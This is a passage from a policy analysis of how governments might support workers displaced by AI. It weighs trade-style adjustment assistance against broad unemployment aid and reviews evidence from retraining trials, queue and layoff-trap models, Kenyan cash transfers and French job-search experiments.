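A TAA petition named an employer and covered people who had lost jobs or hours there. Many of the people AI harms might have no such employer.

New graduates are the clearest example. Slower hiring seems to explain part of the fall in young workers' employment described earlier, while employment of experienced workers in the same fields has held fairly steady, the news site PYMNTS reports. The Warner–Hawley bill would count unfilled positions, but nobody can tell from a count who would have filled them. If a bank that normally hires 50 trainee analysts a year from 2,000 applicants stopped recruiting them, there would be no way to know which 50 AI had displaced.

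Freelancers have a similar problem. A translator with six regular clients may find that two stop sending her work, three send machine translations to correct at half the old rate, and one carries on as before. She has lost most of her income without being laid off. Officials could not tell from her tax returns whether her clients had switched to AI or to a cheaper translator. TAA's investigators could at least question a single employer with a payroll, but an AI programme might have to question six clients about a few thousand dollars each, and deciding her claim would cost more than the benefit itself.

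### The case for aid by cause

The best argument for tying aid to cause is that AI displacement may do more lasting damage than an ordinary layoff. A bookkeeper whose employer goes bankrupt can look for another bookkeeping job, but one whose work AI can do may need a new occupation. Equitable Growth notes that trade-related job losses seem to have harmed people and places more than other losses did. Giving such workers more help would make sense, and TAA-style help is too expensive to give to everyone who loses a job. At $22,500 per person for a year of training and income, helping one million people would cost $22.5 billion, whereas Congress appropriated about $1 billion for TAA in 2010.

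Another argument for tying aid to the cause of job loss is fairness. If a country chooses to allow a technology that makes most people richer, the winners arguably owe something to those who lose their jobs because of it. Economists have made this case about trade since at least 1939, when Nicholas Kaldor pointed out that a tax on the winners from lower tariffs could in principle compensate all of the losers.

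Manning (2025), in *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, recommends that the Labor Department explore a programme modelled partly on TAA. It would target workers in high-risk occupations and could grow as data on automation came in. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in December 2025, would have the department study a "Rapid AI Adjustment Assistance Program". The study would cover how much evidence to require, whether to accept petitions from individuals or groups, whether to give preliminary approval before a full decision, and whether to use AI to help judge claims. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), a discussion draft from June, includes a similar study.

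These are sensible questions, but the Senate bill allows two years to answer them, which is a long wait if displacement is fast. If the bill became law tomorrow, the results could arrive as late as December 2028, and Congress would still have to create the programme.

#### Certifying occupations instead of layoffs

Officials could avoid much of the work of investigating why each person lost a job by listing the occupations that AI is shrinking and helping anyone who loses a job in one of them. The Century Foundation has proposed a similar approach for automation, which would use a Labor Department list and some information about each layoff. Equitable Growth also suggests automatic eligibility for workers in high-risk occupations.

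A list of eligible occupations would have been much faster than TAA's petitions, and it could cover freelancers who could show they had worked in a listed occupation. It would help some people who lost their jobs for other reasons, but that seems a smaller mistake than turning away people who qualify. A list would work well for fast, narrow displacement, such as AI taking over translation, because nearly everyone it covered would have lost their job for that reason. If displacement were slow and broad, officials would have to guess which occupations would shrink most, and a list long enough to be safe would cover so much of the workforce that the government might as well help everyone.

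### The case for helping all displaced workers

Supporters of broader aid think the government should help people who lose their jobs, whatever the cause. As early as 1973, Richard Nixon proposed phasing out TAA in favor of better unemployment benefits for all. The Argument makes the same case: "We don't need Trade Adjustment Assistance for coders." The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* likewise calls for a stronger safety net for people who lose a job "for any reason".

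Broad aid is faster because officials only have to confirm that someone lost a job. It also avoids some unfair disparities. If aid were tied to AI, a programmer who lost a $150,000 job to it could get two years of income and free training, while a warehouse worker laid off by a failing retailer got 26 weeks of benefits. Equitable Growth calls that outcome perverse and recommends a better minimum for all displaced workers, with extra help for those whom AI harms in unusual ways.

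The main recent bill on this side is the Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, which Senator Ron Wyden and three other Democrats introduced in October 2026. According to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026), the bill would set national minimum standards for unemployment insurance, cover more kinds of workers and let benefits last up to 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent. Workers would not have to prove that AI caused their job loss.

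But an unemployment threshold of 8.5 percent suits recessions much better than job losses concentrated in a few occupations or industries. National unemployment stayed below 6 percent from 2004 to 2006, while Chinese imports were closing American factories, so a national trigger at that level would not have extended anyone's benefits. Translators or bookkeepers could also lose their jobs without setting off the trigger if the rest of the economy were healthy. A second trigger based on how long people from particular occupations stay out of work would cover these workers, and officials could calculate it from unemployment claims without asking what caused the layoffs.

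A bill can also fund aid by taxing companies that profit from AI, without requiring laid-off workers to prove that AI caused their job loss. The Make AI Work for Americans Act would create a trust fund for workers, jobseekers and communities, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026).

Some conservatives reject both kinds of aid. Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past programmes did little for the people they were meant to help and raised costs for everyone else. The Mathematica evaluation supports them, but Hyman's results and the US study of wage insurance do not. TAA has done worse at reaching workers than at helping those it reached, and dropping the requirement that a job loss have a particular cause would remove one of the main reasons so many workers never got help.

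## Retraining when many workers need it at once

If training programs stopped requiring that a layoff have a particular cause, more displaced workers would be eligible, but the number of places would not increase. In ordinary times, the number of places probably matters less than whether the courses help, and the evidence on that is mixed. If AI displaced many people within a few years, a shortage of places could become the bigger problem.

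### Federal training vouchers

Most federally funded retraining in the US now falls under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act of 2014. Job seekers go to a public job centre, where a caseworker can approve a voucher for a course. The centres issue about 200,000 vouchers a year at a cost of roughly $500 million, or $2,500 each, according to Jacobs in *AI & the Retraining Challenge*.

The best evidence on the vouchers comes from a randomized trial reported in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. From late 2011 to early 2013, job centres in 28 randomly selected areas assigned more than 34,000 job seekers to three groups. The first group could get everything the centres offered, including vouchers. The second could get help from staff, such as career counselling and skills assessments, but no voucher for 15 months. The third could get only basic services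 such as job listings and computers.

About 77 percent of these job seekers had no education beyond high school, and a quarter had not worked in the previous five years, so most were not professionals between jobs. The trial excluded veterans and people in TAA.

| Effect on total earnings | Surveys, 30 months | Wage records, 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| Adding vouchers to staff help | −$3,684 | −$1,451 |
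| Adding staff help to basic services | about +$7,100 | about +$3,300 |

The gains from staff help were statistically significant, but the losses from vouchers were not. Those losses are also weak evidence that training fails, because many people without a voucher trained anyway. Half of the group with access to vouchers enrolled in a course, compared with 41 percent of the group that had only staff help. If training raised earnings by $5,000 over three years for each of the nine people in every hundred who enrolled only because of the vouchers, the group's average would rise by $450. The trial had no realistic chance of detecting a gain that small on total earnings of about $48,000.

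There are other reasons to doubt the courses, though. Only 41 percent of voucher-group trainees who prepared for a specific occupation found a job in it, and about a fifth of trainees dropped out of a course. The typical trainee finished about eight months into the trial, leaving more than two years for any gains to appear. Some of the most popular courses, such as truck driving and nursing assistance, are also not natural next steps for a displaced accountant.

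The staff-help result is encouraging but a little hard to believe, because people in that group received an average of only 27 more minutes of one-to-one help than the group with basic services. They also attended more workshops and were more likely to earn a credential, which may explain some of the gain. The lower estimate of $3,300 is safer because it comes from wage records, which cover everyone in the trial and don't depend on people's memories. Even on that estimate, the help was worth about $3,000 more per person than it cost.

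### Training for a particular industry

Programmes that train people for one local industry have done much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomized trials with 6,465 participants. The programmes chose industries with good pay and strong demand, such as health care, information technology (IT) and manufacturing, and worked with employers to place their trainees.

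The programs also chose their trainees. In the WorkAdvance trial, applicants had to attend interviews and meet requirements that could include passing a drug test and having sixth- to tenth-grade reading and maths skills. Across the four trials, most participants were Black or Hispanic and had low incomes, but almost all had finished high school.

| Trial | Participants | Earnings gain in year two | Later gain |
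|---|---|---|---|
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | Low-income adults, three programmes | 29% | no later data |
| WorkAdvance | Low-income adults, four programmes | 14% | 11% in years five to six |
| Year Up | High-school graduates aged 18–24 | 39% | 34% in year five |

The fourth trial, Project Quest in San Antonio, supported mostly Hispanic women through one to three years of college courses in health care, and its gains also lasted. For a hypothetical worker who would otherwise earn $20,000 a year, the year-two gains in the table would be $2,800 to $7,800.

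The programmes screened applicants before randomly assigning them, so differences in motivation don't explain the gains. But the results apply only to people who pass the screening. A government that opened the same courses to everyone who lost a job should expect smaller gains. Even with screening, one of the four WorkAdvance programmes had little effect on earnings.

The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of people working in the chosen industry, which was possible only because the industry was hiring. Several of the best results came from IT courses. Per Scholas, a New York programme, raised earnings by 35 percent for people who enrolled around 2004 and by 26 percent for those who enrolled around 2012. A computer-support course might raise earnings much less now. A programme that has spent years building links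 with employers in one industry can't easily switch to another.

Apprenticeships avoid some of this risk because an employer has already committed to the trainee. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records of participants in the federal programmes and found the highest success rate among apprentices. Employers presumably pick promising apprentices, so part of that success comes from selection rather than training. Apprenticeships made up only 2 percent of federally funded training in 2023–24.

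### Can workers in AI-exposed jobs retrain?

None of these trials was designed to study AI. The closest evidence comes from *How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025), which uses federal training records from 2012 to 2024. The paper calls an occupation exposed if AI could do many of its tasks. Common exposed occupations among the trainees were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

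The study compares people who took a federally funded course with similar people who received only job-search help. For trainees from occupations exposed to AI, the gain in earnings rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Most of the gain came from moving into less exposed work. In the study's 2025 version, Hyman and colleagues found that exposed workers who trained for other AI-heavy jobs gained about $1,040 a quarter, compared with $1,470 for exposed workers overall. A displaced clerk may therefore benefit more from training for an occupation that AI affects less than from learning AI skills.

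A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, more than a quarter of what these trainees had earned before. That is large for a short course, and about the same as the gains in the best screened programmes. Some of it may be due to selection, since caseworkers decide who gets a voucher and may favor people who were likely to do well anyway. The two groups had similar earnings beforehand, which reduces this concern, but earnings records don't show who is determined to change career. The 2025 version could also use only the 22 percent of training records that listed occupations, and followed people for just three quarters after they left the programme.

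The timing matters more for displacement by AI. In the 2025 version, most of the gains came from the years when employers struggled to fill jobs. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate is worth more when employers have to consider applicants they would normally pass over. If AI weakened hiring, the gain might be closer to the earlier $1,000 a quarter, or disappear.

Jacobs and Canedy are more pessimistic about the federal system. They report that 27 percent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 percent to the same industry. But only about 5 percent of their participants received training, so their results mostly describe people who got job-search help. In the 2025 version of the retrainability study, which covered trainees, only a small share stayed in the same detailed occupation. Training may well help people change occupation, but the US trains few of the people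 who use its job centres.

### Why speed matters when the total is fixed

Suppose a region's colleges and employers can move 1,000 displaced workers a year into new occupations, and AI will eventually displace 10,000. If the layoffs are spread evenly over ten years, nobody has to wait. If they all happen within two and a half years, 4,000 people join the queue each year while 1,000 leave it, and 7,500 are still waiting when the layoffs stop. The last of them finds a place seven and a half years later, and the average wait is almost four years. (All of these figures are invented.)

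The region could avoid this by adding training places quickly, but US programmes have sometimes lacked the money to do so. In 2012, when unemployment averaged about 8 percent, funding for the two main federal programmes was at its lowest in more than a decade. Mathematica found that many areas in its trial ran out of training money at some point, and that some job centres closed.

*Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem. The model fixes how much work AI eventually automates and varies only how quickly that happens.

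| Symbol | Meaning | Main value |
|---|---|---|
| i | Share of all work that AI eventually automates | 35% |
| a | Share of that automation already in place | starts at 10% |
| k | Speed of adoption | 0.30 (slow) or 1 (fast) |
| U | Displaced workers still retraining or looking for work | starts at 0 |
| r | A worker's yearly completion rate when there is no crowding | 1.26 |
| Z | The most workers the system can move into new jobs in a year | 2.625% of the workforce |
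| M | Workers who actually move into new jobs in a year | calculated |
| V | Value to a worker of staying in the queue | calculated |
| d | Value to a worker of leaving the labor force | varies |

(Levy Yeyati writes κ for k and ρ₀ for r.)

#### Adoption and layoffs

Adoption follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fastest halfway through and slow again at the end:

yearly rise in a = k × a × (1 − a)

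The rise in a from 10 to 90 percent takes 14.6 years on the slow path (k = 0.30) and 4.4 years on the fast path (k = 1). Each unit of automated work displaces one worker, so the share of the workforce displaced per year is i × k × a × (1 − a). This share peaks when a is one half, at 2.6 percent on the slow path (0.35 × 0.30 × ¼) and 8.75 percent on the fast path. Both paths displace 31.5 percent of the workforce in total, because 10 percent of the automation is already in place at the start.

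#### The queue

The queue grows when people lose jobs and shrinks when they start new ones or give up:

yearly change in U = newly displaced − M − people who leave the labor force

The limit on completions is what makes speed costly:

M = Z × (1 − exp(−rU/Z))

Here exp(−x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power −x. When the queue is short, M is close to rU and everyone progresses at the normal rate, which takes an average of nine and a half months at r = 1.26. When the queue is long, M approaches Z, and further arrivals hardly raise the number of people who get jobs.

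Dividing M by U gives the completion rate for one worker. If x stands for rU/Z, that rate is r multiplied by

(1 − exp(−x)) / x

Here x is the number of people who would finish in a year without crowding, divided by the most the system can handle. At x = 2, for example, the formula gives (1 − exp(−2)) / 2, or 43 percent of the normal rate.

| x | Queue, as a share of the workforce | Completion rate, as a share of normal | Average wait | Capacity in use |
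|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0% | 79% | 12 months | 39% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 63% | 15 months | 63% |
| 2 | 4.2% | 43% | 22 months | 86% |
| 4 | 8.3% | 25% | 39 months | 98% |

The waits apply if the queue stays the same length and nobody gives up. When x rises from 2 to 4, the queue doubles, but the number of people who get jobs each year rises by only about 14 percent.

Each new arrival therefore slows everyone else in the queue. At the peak of the slow path, one more displaced worker costs society the equivalent of 2.5 years of average earnings, of which 1.29 years falls on others in the queue. Five years after the peak, the cost to others is 0.46 years, partly because the queue is less crowded and partly because the model discounts later losses. An employer who automates at the peak pays none of this cost, so it may be profitable to automate sooner than is good for society.

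#### Wages in the new jobs

In the model, displaced workers move into a sector that AI does not automate, and wages there fall as more of them arrive. A faster transition concentrates these arrivals into a shorter period. With the model's main parameter values, wages in that sector end up about 22 percent below their starting level on the slow path. Crowding therefore reduces what workers gain from retraining, as well as making it take longer.

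#### The decision to leave

From time to time, a worker in the queue gets a chance to leave the labor force, for example through disability insurance or early retirement. The worker weighs d, which includes benefits, free time and the trouble of applying, against V, which depends on how soon a job is likely and what it will pay. If d is at least as large as V, the worker leaves for good. Because d differs between people, the model gives a yearly rate of leaving:

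rate of leaving = c / (1 + exp(λV − γ))

Here the chance comes up c = 0.29 times a year. The numbers λ = 59.11 and γ = 43.78 set how sharply people respond and at what point. V is a share of 13.4 years' average pay, which is roughly what a displaced worker could still expect to earn, with later years discounted.

In the model, a moderate fall in workers' prospects (V) can greatly increase the share of people who leave the queue. About 27 percent leave each year when V is 0.70, compared with fewer than 1 percent when it is 0.80. Much of the model's main result depends on whether real people respond this sharply.

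### What the simulation finds

Shortening the transition from 14.6 years to 4.4 raises the share of displaced workers who permanently leave the labor force from 8 to 26 percent. Per hundred people in the original workforce, the number rises from 2.5 to 8.2. With half the capacity, the same shortening raises the share of displaced workers who leave from 24 to 45 percent.

This is a calibrated simulation, not a forecast or a measurement. Levy Yeyati chose λ and γ partly to make the slow path produce 8 percent, so that figure is an input. It comes from a January 2024 survey that found about 8 percent of displaced workers out of the labor force, after adjusting for age and excluding those still looking for work. Some of the workers counted may return, so the figure is an imperfect measure of permanent exit. The 26 percent is a result of the model, and its reliability depends on several assumptions.

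Nobody has measured Z. Its main value simply equals the peak rate of layoffs on the slow path, about 4.5 million people a year in a workforce of 170 million. Federal programmes trained 37,119 displaced workers in the 2024 programme year, but most people find new jobs without a course, so Z has to include employers' capacity to hire and train as well as colleges' capacity. A queue for classroom places describes retraining as a nurse well, but it describes an office clerk applying for a job in a shop less well.

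The main simulation also holds capacity (Z) fixed. When Levy Yeyati lets it grow by 5 percent a year, the estimated cost of the faster transition falls only slightly, because layoffs peak after about two years, before capacity has grown much. Doubling capacity beforehand would help far more. At the peak of the slow path, it would cut the cost that each extra displaced worker imposes on others from 1.29 years of earnings to 0.31.

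AI tutoring, which is not included in the model, could raise capacity much faster than that. A good AI tutor available to everyone at low cost would remove the shortage of instructors and might shorten courses. But it would not create supervised hospital placements for trainee nurses, licences for electricians or employers willing to take on beginners. The benefit would probably be largest for office and technical skills, which are also the skills AI is most likely to devalue.

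Of the model's assumptions, the safe sector is the least realistic if displacement is broad. Each worker in the model is displaced only once and can then move to a job in that sector. If AI later automated those jobs too, people would rejoin the queue, and some courses would be obsolete before trainees finished them. The simulation is therefore a better guide to fast displacement that leaves whole sectors untouched.

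The model counts every automated job as a displaced worker, but over 14.6 years many workers would reach retirement age anyway, and employers could shrink by not replacing them. The model may therefore understate the advantage of slower automation. It also assumes workers correctly foresee how long the queue will be. Many would probably be too optimistic at first, as the people who left jobs in the OpenResearch trial were, and would stay in the queue longer than the model predicts.

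#### Is the faster transition worth it?

Faster adoption also brings its benefits sooner. Levy Yeyati calculates that the remaining automation would have to raise labor productivity by 12 percent for the faster path to increase economic output, or by 7.2 percent if time outside work also has value. Levy Yeyati compares these thresholds with gains of about 4 to 9 percent estimated by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

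Those estimates don't fit the scenario well, because they don't assume that AI automates 35 percent of all work. AI that did so might well raise productivity by more than 12 percent, in which case the faster path would do better on both measures. But the calculation treats a dollar gained by a shareholder as equal to a dollar lost by a displaced worker, so a better result would not mean that the workers were better off.

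### Income support for people in the queue

Income support can make it easier to wait for a new job or to stop looking for one, depending on what people must do to receive it.

Unemployment insurance goes only to people who are looking for work, so it raises V. Wage insurance also raises V, because it makes the eventual job worth more. Disability insurance and early-retirement pensions go to people who have stopped working, so they raise d. Unconditional cash goes to everyone and adds the same amount to V and d, so in the model it does not affect the choice. In practice, the cash might let one person finish a long course and another stop working a few years early.

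There is reasonable evidence that unemployment insurance keeps people in the labor force. Levy Yeyati cites research on Americans who had been out of work for at least 26 weeks between 2007 and 2011. In an average month, 7.8 percent of them found a job and 9.3 percent left the labor force. Ten more weeks of benefits reduced the monthly chance of leaving by about half a percentage point and had little effect on finding work. The model bases how strongly workers respond on this result and on an assumption that a quarter of the exits would last. That is a lot to infer from a ten-week extension, since a crowded queue could last for years.

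Benefits would also have to last much longer than they do now. With no crowding, about half of the people in the model's queue would still be there after 26 weeks, when most states' benefits end, and 8 percent would be there after two years. At x = 4, 86 percent would still be there after 26 weeks and 54 percent after two years, so even TAA's two years of income support would run out for most people before they had a new job.

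But a government should not necessarily keep everyone in a crowded queue. A 62-year-old who would rather retire, but stays enrolled to keep her benefits, may be taking a place that a 35-year-old needs. Letting her leave with a decent income would shorten the wait for others. Much more would be lost if the 35-year-old left the labor force, because the queue will eventually clear and he could have worked for another 30 years. Older displaced workers already leave more often. In the 2024 survey, 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67 had left the labor force, compared with 4 percent of those under 35.

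A sensible scheme would therefore make early retirement easier for older workers and pay younger ones for as long as they had to wait for a place on a course, without requiring them to start one at once. TAA's enrolment deadline did little harm when colleges had room. If a similar rule applied in a sudden wave of layoffs, everyone would apply for the same places in the same few months, and some would take any available course just to keep their income.

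## From a pilot to a whole economy

Researchers can't learn about queues for retraining places from a trial that sends a few hundred extra people to college, because the colleges still have room. Cash pilots are likewise too small to affect the local economy. A national programme would change spending, prices, competition for jobs and employers' decisions about what to automate.

Money that recipients spend becomes income for shopkeepers and their staff, who then spend part of it. But if the government raises the money through taxes, taxpayers have less to spend, so total spending rises only if recipients spend a larger share of the money than taxpayers would have.

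Some of the extra spending would push up prices instead of output, most likely in housing. OpenResearch recipients put about $52 of their $1,000 a month towards higher rent. One tenant can use $52 to move to a better flat. If every tenant in a city tried this and nobody built more homes, they would bid up rents and end up in much the same flats, with the $52 going to landlords. Rents alone would not cancel the benefit, since $52 is only about 5 percent of the payment, but the true figure may be higher because participants probably underreported their spending.

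When people compete for jobs, help that gets one person hired sooner may leave someone else waiting longer. Employers would also adjust how much they automate, since that decision depends partly on wages and expected sales.

### Large transfers in rural Kenya

The best experiment on spending and prices comes from western Kenya. In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022) studied one-time transfers of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households. GiveDirectly, which one of the researchers co-founded, paid the money in three instalments over eight months. Households qualified if their home had a thatched roof, and about a third did.

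The study covered 653 villages. In some clusters of neighboring villages, the researchers randomly chose two-thirds of the villages to receive money, and in others only one-third. This let them compare places with a lot of new money nearby to places with little, and follow households that received nothing. The transfers were very large for the area, equal to about 16 percent of a year's local output in the villages that received them during the program's busiest 12 months.

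Most households answered the final survey about a year after the last large payment. The results below are in dollars adjusted for Kenya's lower prices. Each transfer was worth $1,871 in these adjusted dollars.

| Yearly effect per household | Recipients | Non-recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | +$339 | +$335 |
| Income, without the transfer | +$136 (could be chance) | +$225 |
| Wage earnings | +$74 (could be chance) | +$183 |

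People who received no transfer were spending 13 percent more than they otherwise would have. Their wages had risen because local businesses were selling more. Business revenue rose by 65 percent in the villages that received transfers and by 48 percent in those that did not. The people without transfers had not borrowed or sold assets to fund their extra spending, and recipients had given them little directly.

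Prices rose by only 0.1 percent on average, according to the researchers' monthly records of 70 products in 61 markets. Even in the months when the most money arrived, the increase was probably less than 1 percent.

Egger and colleagues estimate that each dollar transferred raised local output by about $2.50 over 29 months. A simple calculation gives a similar figure. Recipients spent roughly 76 cents of each dollar on things that local people produced or sold. If those local people spent 76 percent of their new income in the same way, and so on, the total would be 0.76 + 0.76² + 0.76³ + ..., or about $3.20. The $2.50 estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 1.4, so the data don't firmly rule out a gain of less than a dollar. The increase in non-recipients' spending is much more certain.

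#### Would the same happen in a rich country?

The Kenyan money came from donors abroad, so nobody in the area paid for it. This is the main reason not to apply the $2.50 figure to a national programme. Suppose, using invented figures, that recipients spend 90 cents of each dollar and the people taxed to fund it would have spent 60 cents. The first round of extra spending is then 30 cents, not 90. The Kenyan transfers were also too small to affect national interest rates, whereas a central bank might raise rates if a large programme threatened to cause inflation.

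Inflation would also depend on spare capacity. Egger and colleagues suggest, as a speculative explanation, that Kenyan businesses could serve more customers without hiring or investing. The average non-farm business saw only 1.9 customers an hour, and a miller spent much of the day waiting for people to bring grain. An economy losing office jobs would have spare capacity too, but mostly people who used to process claims or answer calls and could not quickly build flats or staff hospitals. Extra cash might therefore have little effect on the price of services that AI had made cheap, but raise rents and the price of care much more.

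The experiment provides little reassurance about housing. Land prices rose by an estimated 9 to 14 percent, though the increase could be due to chance. Food prices have responded more to transfers elsewhere than in Kenya. Egger and colleagues cite a study from the Philippines in which transfers raised the price of protein-rich foods by 5 to 7 percent.

The benefit of transfers to people who don't receive them probably does carry over, as long as businesses can meet the extra demand. Alaska's dividend, which did not reduce employment, may be a small example. The same process should work in reverse, so a town whose insurance office closed would also lose some jobs in its cafés and shops.

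### Job-search help in France

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes a French experiment that tested whether helping some job seekers harms others. The programme was for people under 30 who had at least a two-year degree and had typically been unemployed for six months or more. The government paid private agencies up to 2,100 euros per person to find them lasting work. Each participant got a dedicated adviser, who was supposed to meet them weekly.

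In each of 235 local labor markets, the researchers randomly chose whether agencies would offer help to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of eligible job seekers. They then randomly chose which job seekers would get the offer. This meant they could compare people without an offer in areas where others got one with similar people in areas where nobody did.

These are the results after eight months for people who had no job at the start. A long-term job means a permanent contract or one lasting at least six months.

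| | Chance of having a long-term job, compared with areas without the programme |
|---|---|
| Offered help | +0.4 points (could be chance) |
| Not offered help, in an area where others were | −2.1 points |

An ordinary trial would have compared the two groups within the same areas and found that the offer raised employment by 2.5 percentage points. Most of that gap came from the second group doing worse. The gains had also disappeared after twelve months, according to *Asistencia e Inserción Laboral para Jóvenes en Francia*, a summary by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run randomized trials.

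The 2.1-point loss is uncertain. It is statistically significant only by a lenient standard, it appeared mainly among men, and it did not clearly grow with the share of eligible graduates offered help. That last result is weaker evidence against the loss than it seems, because eligible graduates made up only about 19 percent of the young job seekers competing for work. Offering help to 75 percent of them instead of 25 percent raised the share of all young job seekers offered help by less than 10 percentage points.

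The loss is more believable because it was larger where graduates mostly competed with one another, and in areas of high unemployment after the 2008 recession began. J-PAL reports that in the most competitive markets, people without an offer were 7.7 percentage points less likely to be employed. Findings differ on how common such losses are. Crépon and colleagues cite British research that found no significant harm to people outside a programme and Danish research that found signs of substantial harm.

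France is a much closer match than Kenya to a rich economy losing office jobs. If AI reduced openings for graduates, many people with similar qualifications would compete for the same vacancies, and the French losses were largest under those conditions. But the French programme mostly helped people search for jobs. Training that moves an office worker into nursing could do less harm to other job seekers, because hospitals may have posts they can't fill.

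The result should also lower expectations for some of the more successful American programmes. Mathematica's trial of help from job-centre staff compared people who used the same centres and may have competed for the same jobs. If most displaced workers received either that help or wage insurance in a slump, the benefit to the country could be considerably smaller than the benefit to each participant.

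### When working less helps someone else

Competition for jobs also changes how much it matters if cash leads people to work less. Suppose a government pays 1,000 people a guaranteed income and 39 fewer of them work, which is the proportion OpenResearch found. If employers are already struggling to hire, most of those 39 jobs stay empty, and the country loses what the workers would have produced. If each opening attracts ten suitable applicants, other people might fill 35 of them. Total employment then falls by only four, and 35 jobs have in effect moved from people who preferred to give them up to people who wanted them. The new workers also pay taxes and may stop claiming benefits, which offsets some of the government's loss. (The 35 is invented.)

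Crépon and colleagues use a model of job search that covers both situations. At one extreme, employers create a new job whenever another worker becomes available, so how hard one person searches doesn't affect anyone else's chances of finding work. At the other extreme, the number of jobs is fixed, so each person who finds one keeps someone else from getting it. Most labor markets fall between the two, and are closer to the second when demand for workers is weak.

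Reduced work is harmless only if unemployed people nearby can do the jobs that others leave. High overall unemployment doesn't guarantee this. If a nurse uses a guaranteed income to cut her hours, a displaced bookkeeper cannot take them over, so the hospital is short of nurses even while offices have hundreds of applicants for each post. The employer must also still want to hire a person. If AI can do a clerk's work for slightly more than the clerk's wage, the employer may buy software when the clerk resigns instead of hiring a job seeker.

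*Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates a labor market in which AI systems compete with people for each opening. Unemployment rises by 4.1 percentage points when AI costs 70 percent of the human wage, and by 9.2 points when it costs as much as a person. Cheaper AI displaces fewer people because it leads firms to expand, and people get some of the new positions. The result also depends on how much more customers buy when prices fall. With AI at 70 percent of the wage, unemployment rises by 7.2 points if they buy only a little more, and by almost nothing if they buy a lot more. The simulation keeps wages fixed and assumes an endless supply of AI applicants, so its numbers are not forecasts, but it shows why a vacancy that one person leaves might be filled by AI instead of another person.

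Reduced work also does more harm if it outlasts the shortage of jobs. Employers may eventually respond to a large pool of available workers by investing and creating more jobs. A payment that leads a 35-year-old to leave the labor force for good could help another job seeker this year but leave employers short of workers a decade later. A short program during a slump carries less of that risk.

There is a reasonable case for worrying less about people working less when jobs are scarce. The case is strongest when people leave jobs that many others can do and that employers are not about to automate. But no experiment has directly tested whether a guaranteed income opens up jobs for other people in a slump.

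### The AI Layoff Trap

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a model in which firms automate so much that they reduce their combined profits. A firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps the whole saving in wages, but the worker then spends less, and most of the lost sales fall on the firm's competitors.

The following example uses the paper's illustrative proportions for AI costs, spending and replaced income. The other values are invented.

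| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| w | Yearly wage for one job | $50,000 |
| c | Yearly cost of having AI do it | $15,000 |
| λ | Share of income that workers spend on the industry's products | 50% |
| η | Share of lost wages that displaced workers replace through new jobs or benefits | 30% |
| N | Number of identical competing firms | 10 |
| k | How steeply the cost of integrating AI rises | $70,000 |

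The demand lost for each automated job is

ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w

or 0.5 × 0.7 × $50,000 = $17,500. Since ten firms share the industry's sales equally, the firm that automates the job loses only $1,750 of this. It saves $35,000 in labor costs, so it comes out $33,250 ahead before the cost of integration. Taken together, the ten firms gain only $17,500.

Firms automate the easiest jobs first. The cost of integrating the next one is k times the share already automated, so each firm stops when that cost equals its own gain. This happens at 33,250/70,000, or 47.5 percent of jobs. The level that would maximize the firms' combined profits is 17,500/70,000, or 25 percent. The gap between the two is the model's key expression:

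excess automation = ℓ × (1 − 1/N) / k

In the example, the gap is 22.5 percentage points. Firms can foresee the problem and still not avoid it, because each one does better by automating regardless of what the others do. The gap grows with the number of competitors and disappears if there is only one firm.

#### What each kind of support changes

Because a UBI goes equally to people with and without jobs, it raises the industry's total sales but doesn't change the $17,500 of spending that each layoff removes. Firms therefore automate as much as before. Wage insurance, severance pay and unemployment benefits go only to people who have lost jobs, so they reduce the spending lost per layoff (ℓ).

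| Policy | Demand lost per automated job | Jobs that firms automate | Level with the highest combined profits | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new support | $17,500 | 47.5% | 25.0% | 22.5 points |
| UBI | $17,500 | 47.5% | 25.0% | 22.5 points |
| Publicly funded aid that raises η to 60% | $10,000 | 48.6% | 35.7% | 12.9 points |
| Employer-paid severance of $10,000 | $12,500 | 33.9% | 17.9% | 16.1 points |

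Publicly funded aid narrows the gap without preventing any layoffs. Firms even automate slightly more, because each layoff reduces their sales by less, but the automation does less damage to demand. Severance does prevent layoffs, because the employer has to pay it. Wage insurance would replace little spending if few employers were hiring, which the model leaves out.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas favor a tax on each automated job equal to the sales that other firms lose. In the example, the tax is $15,750 and would reduce automation to 25 percent. They also warn that a UBI could raise profits, attract new firms and so widen the gap. They say their results apply to the UBI in their model, not to every UBI design.

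#### What critics could attack

The size of the problem depends heavily on how much of their lost income displaced workers replace. If η were 75 percent, roughly what the senior Pennsylvania workers' losses after five years imply, the gap in the example would shrink from 22.5 points to 8. The gap would be larger in the first year or two, or if new jobs were scarce. If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed 100 percent and firms would automate too little.

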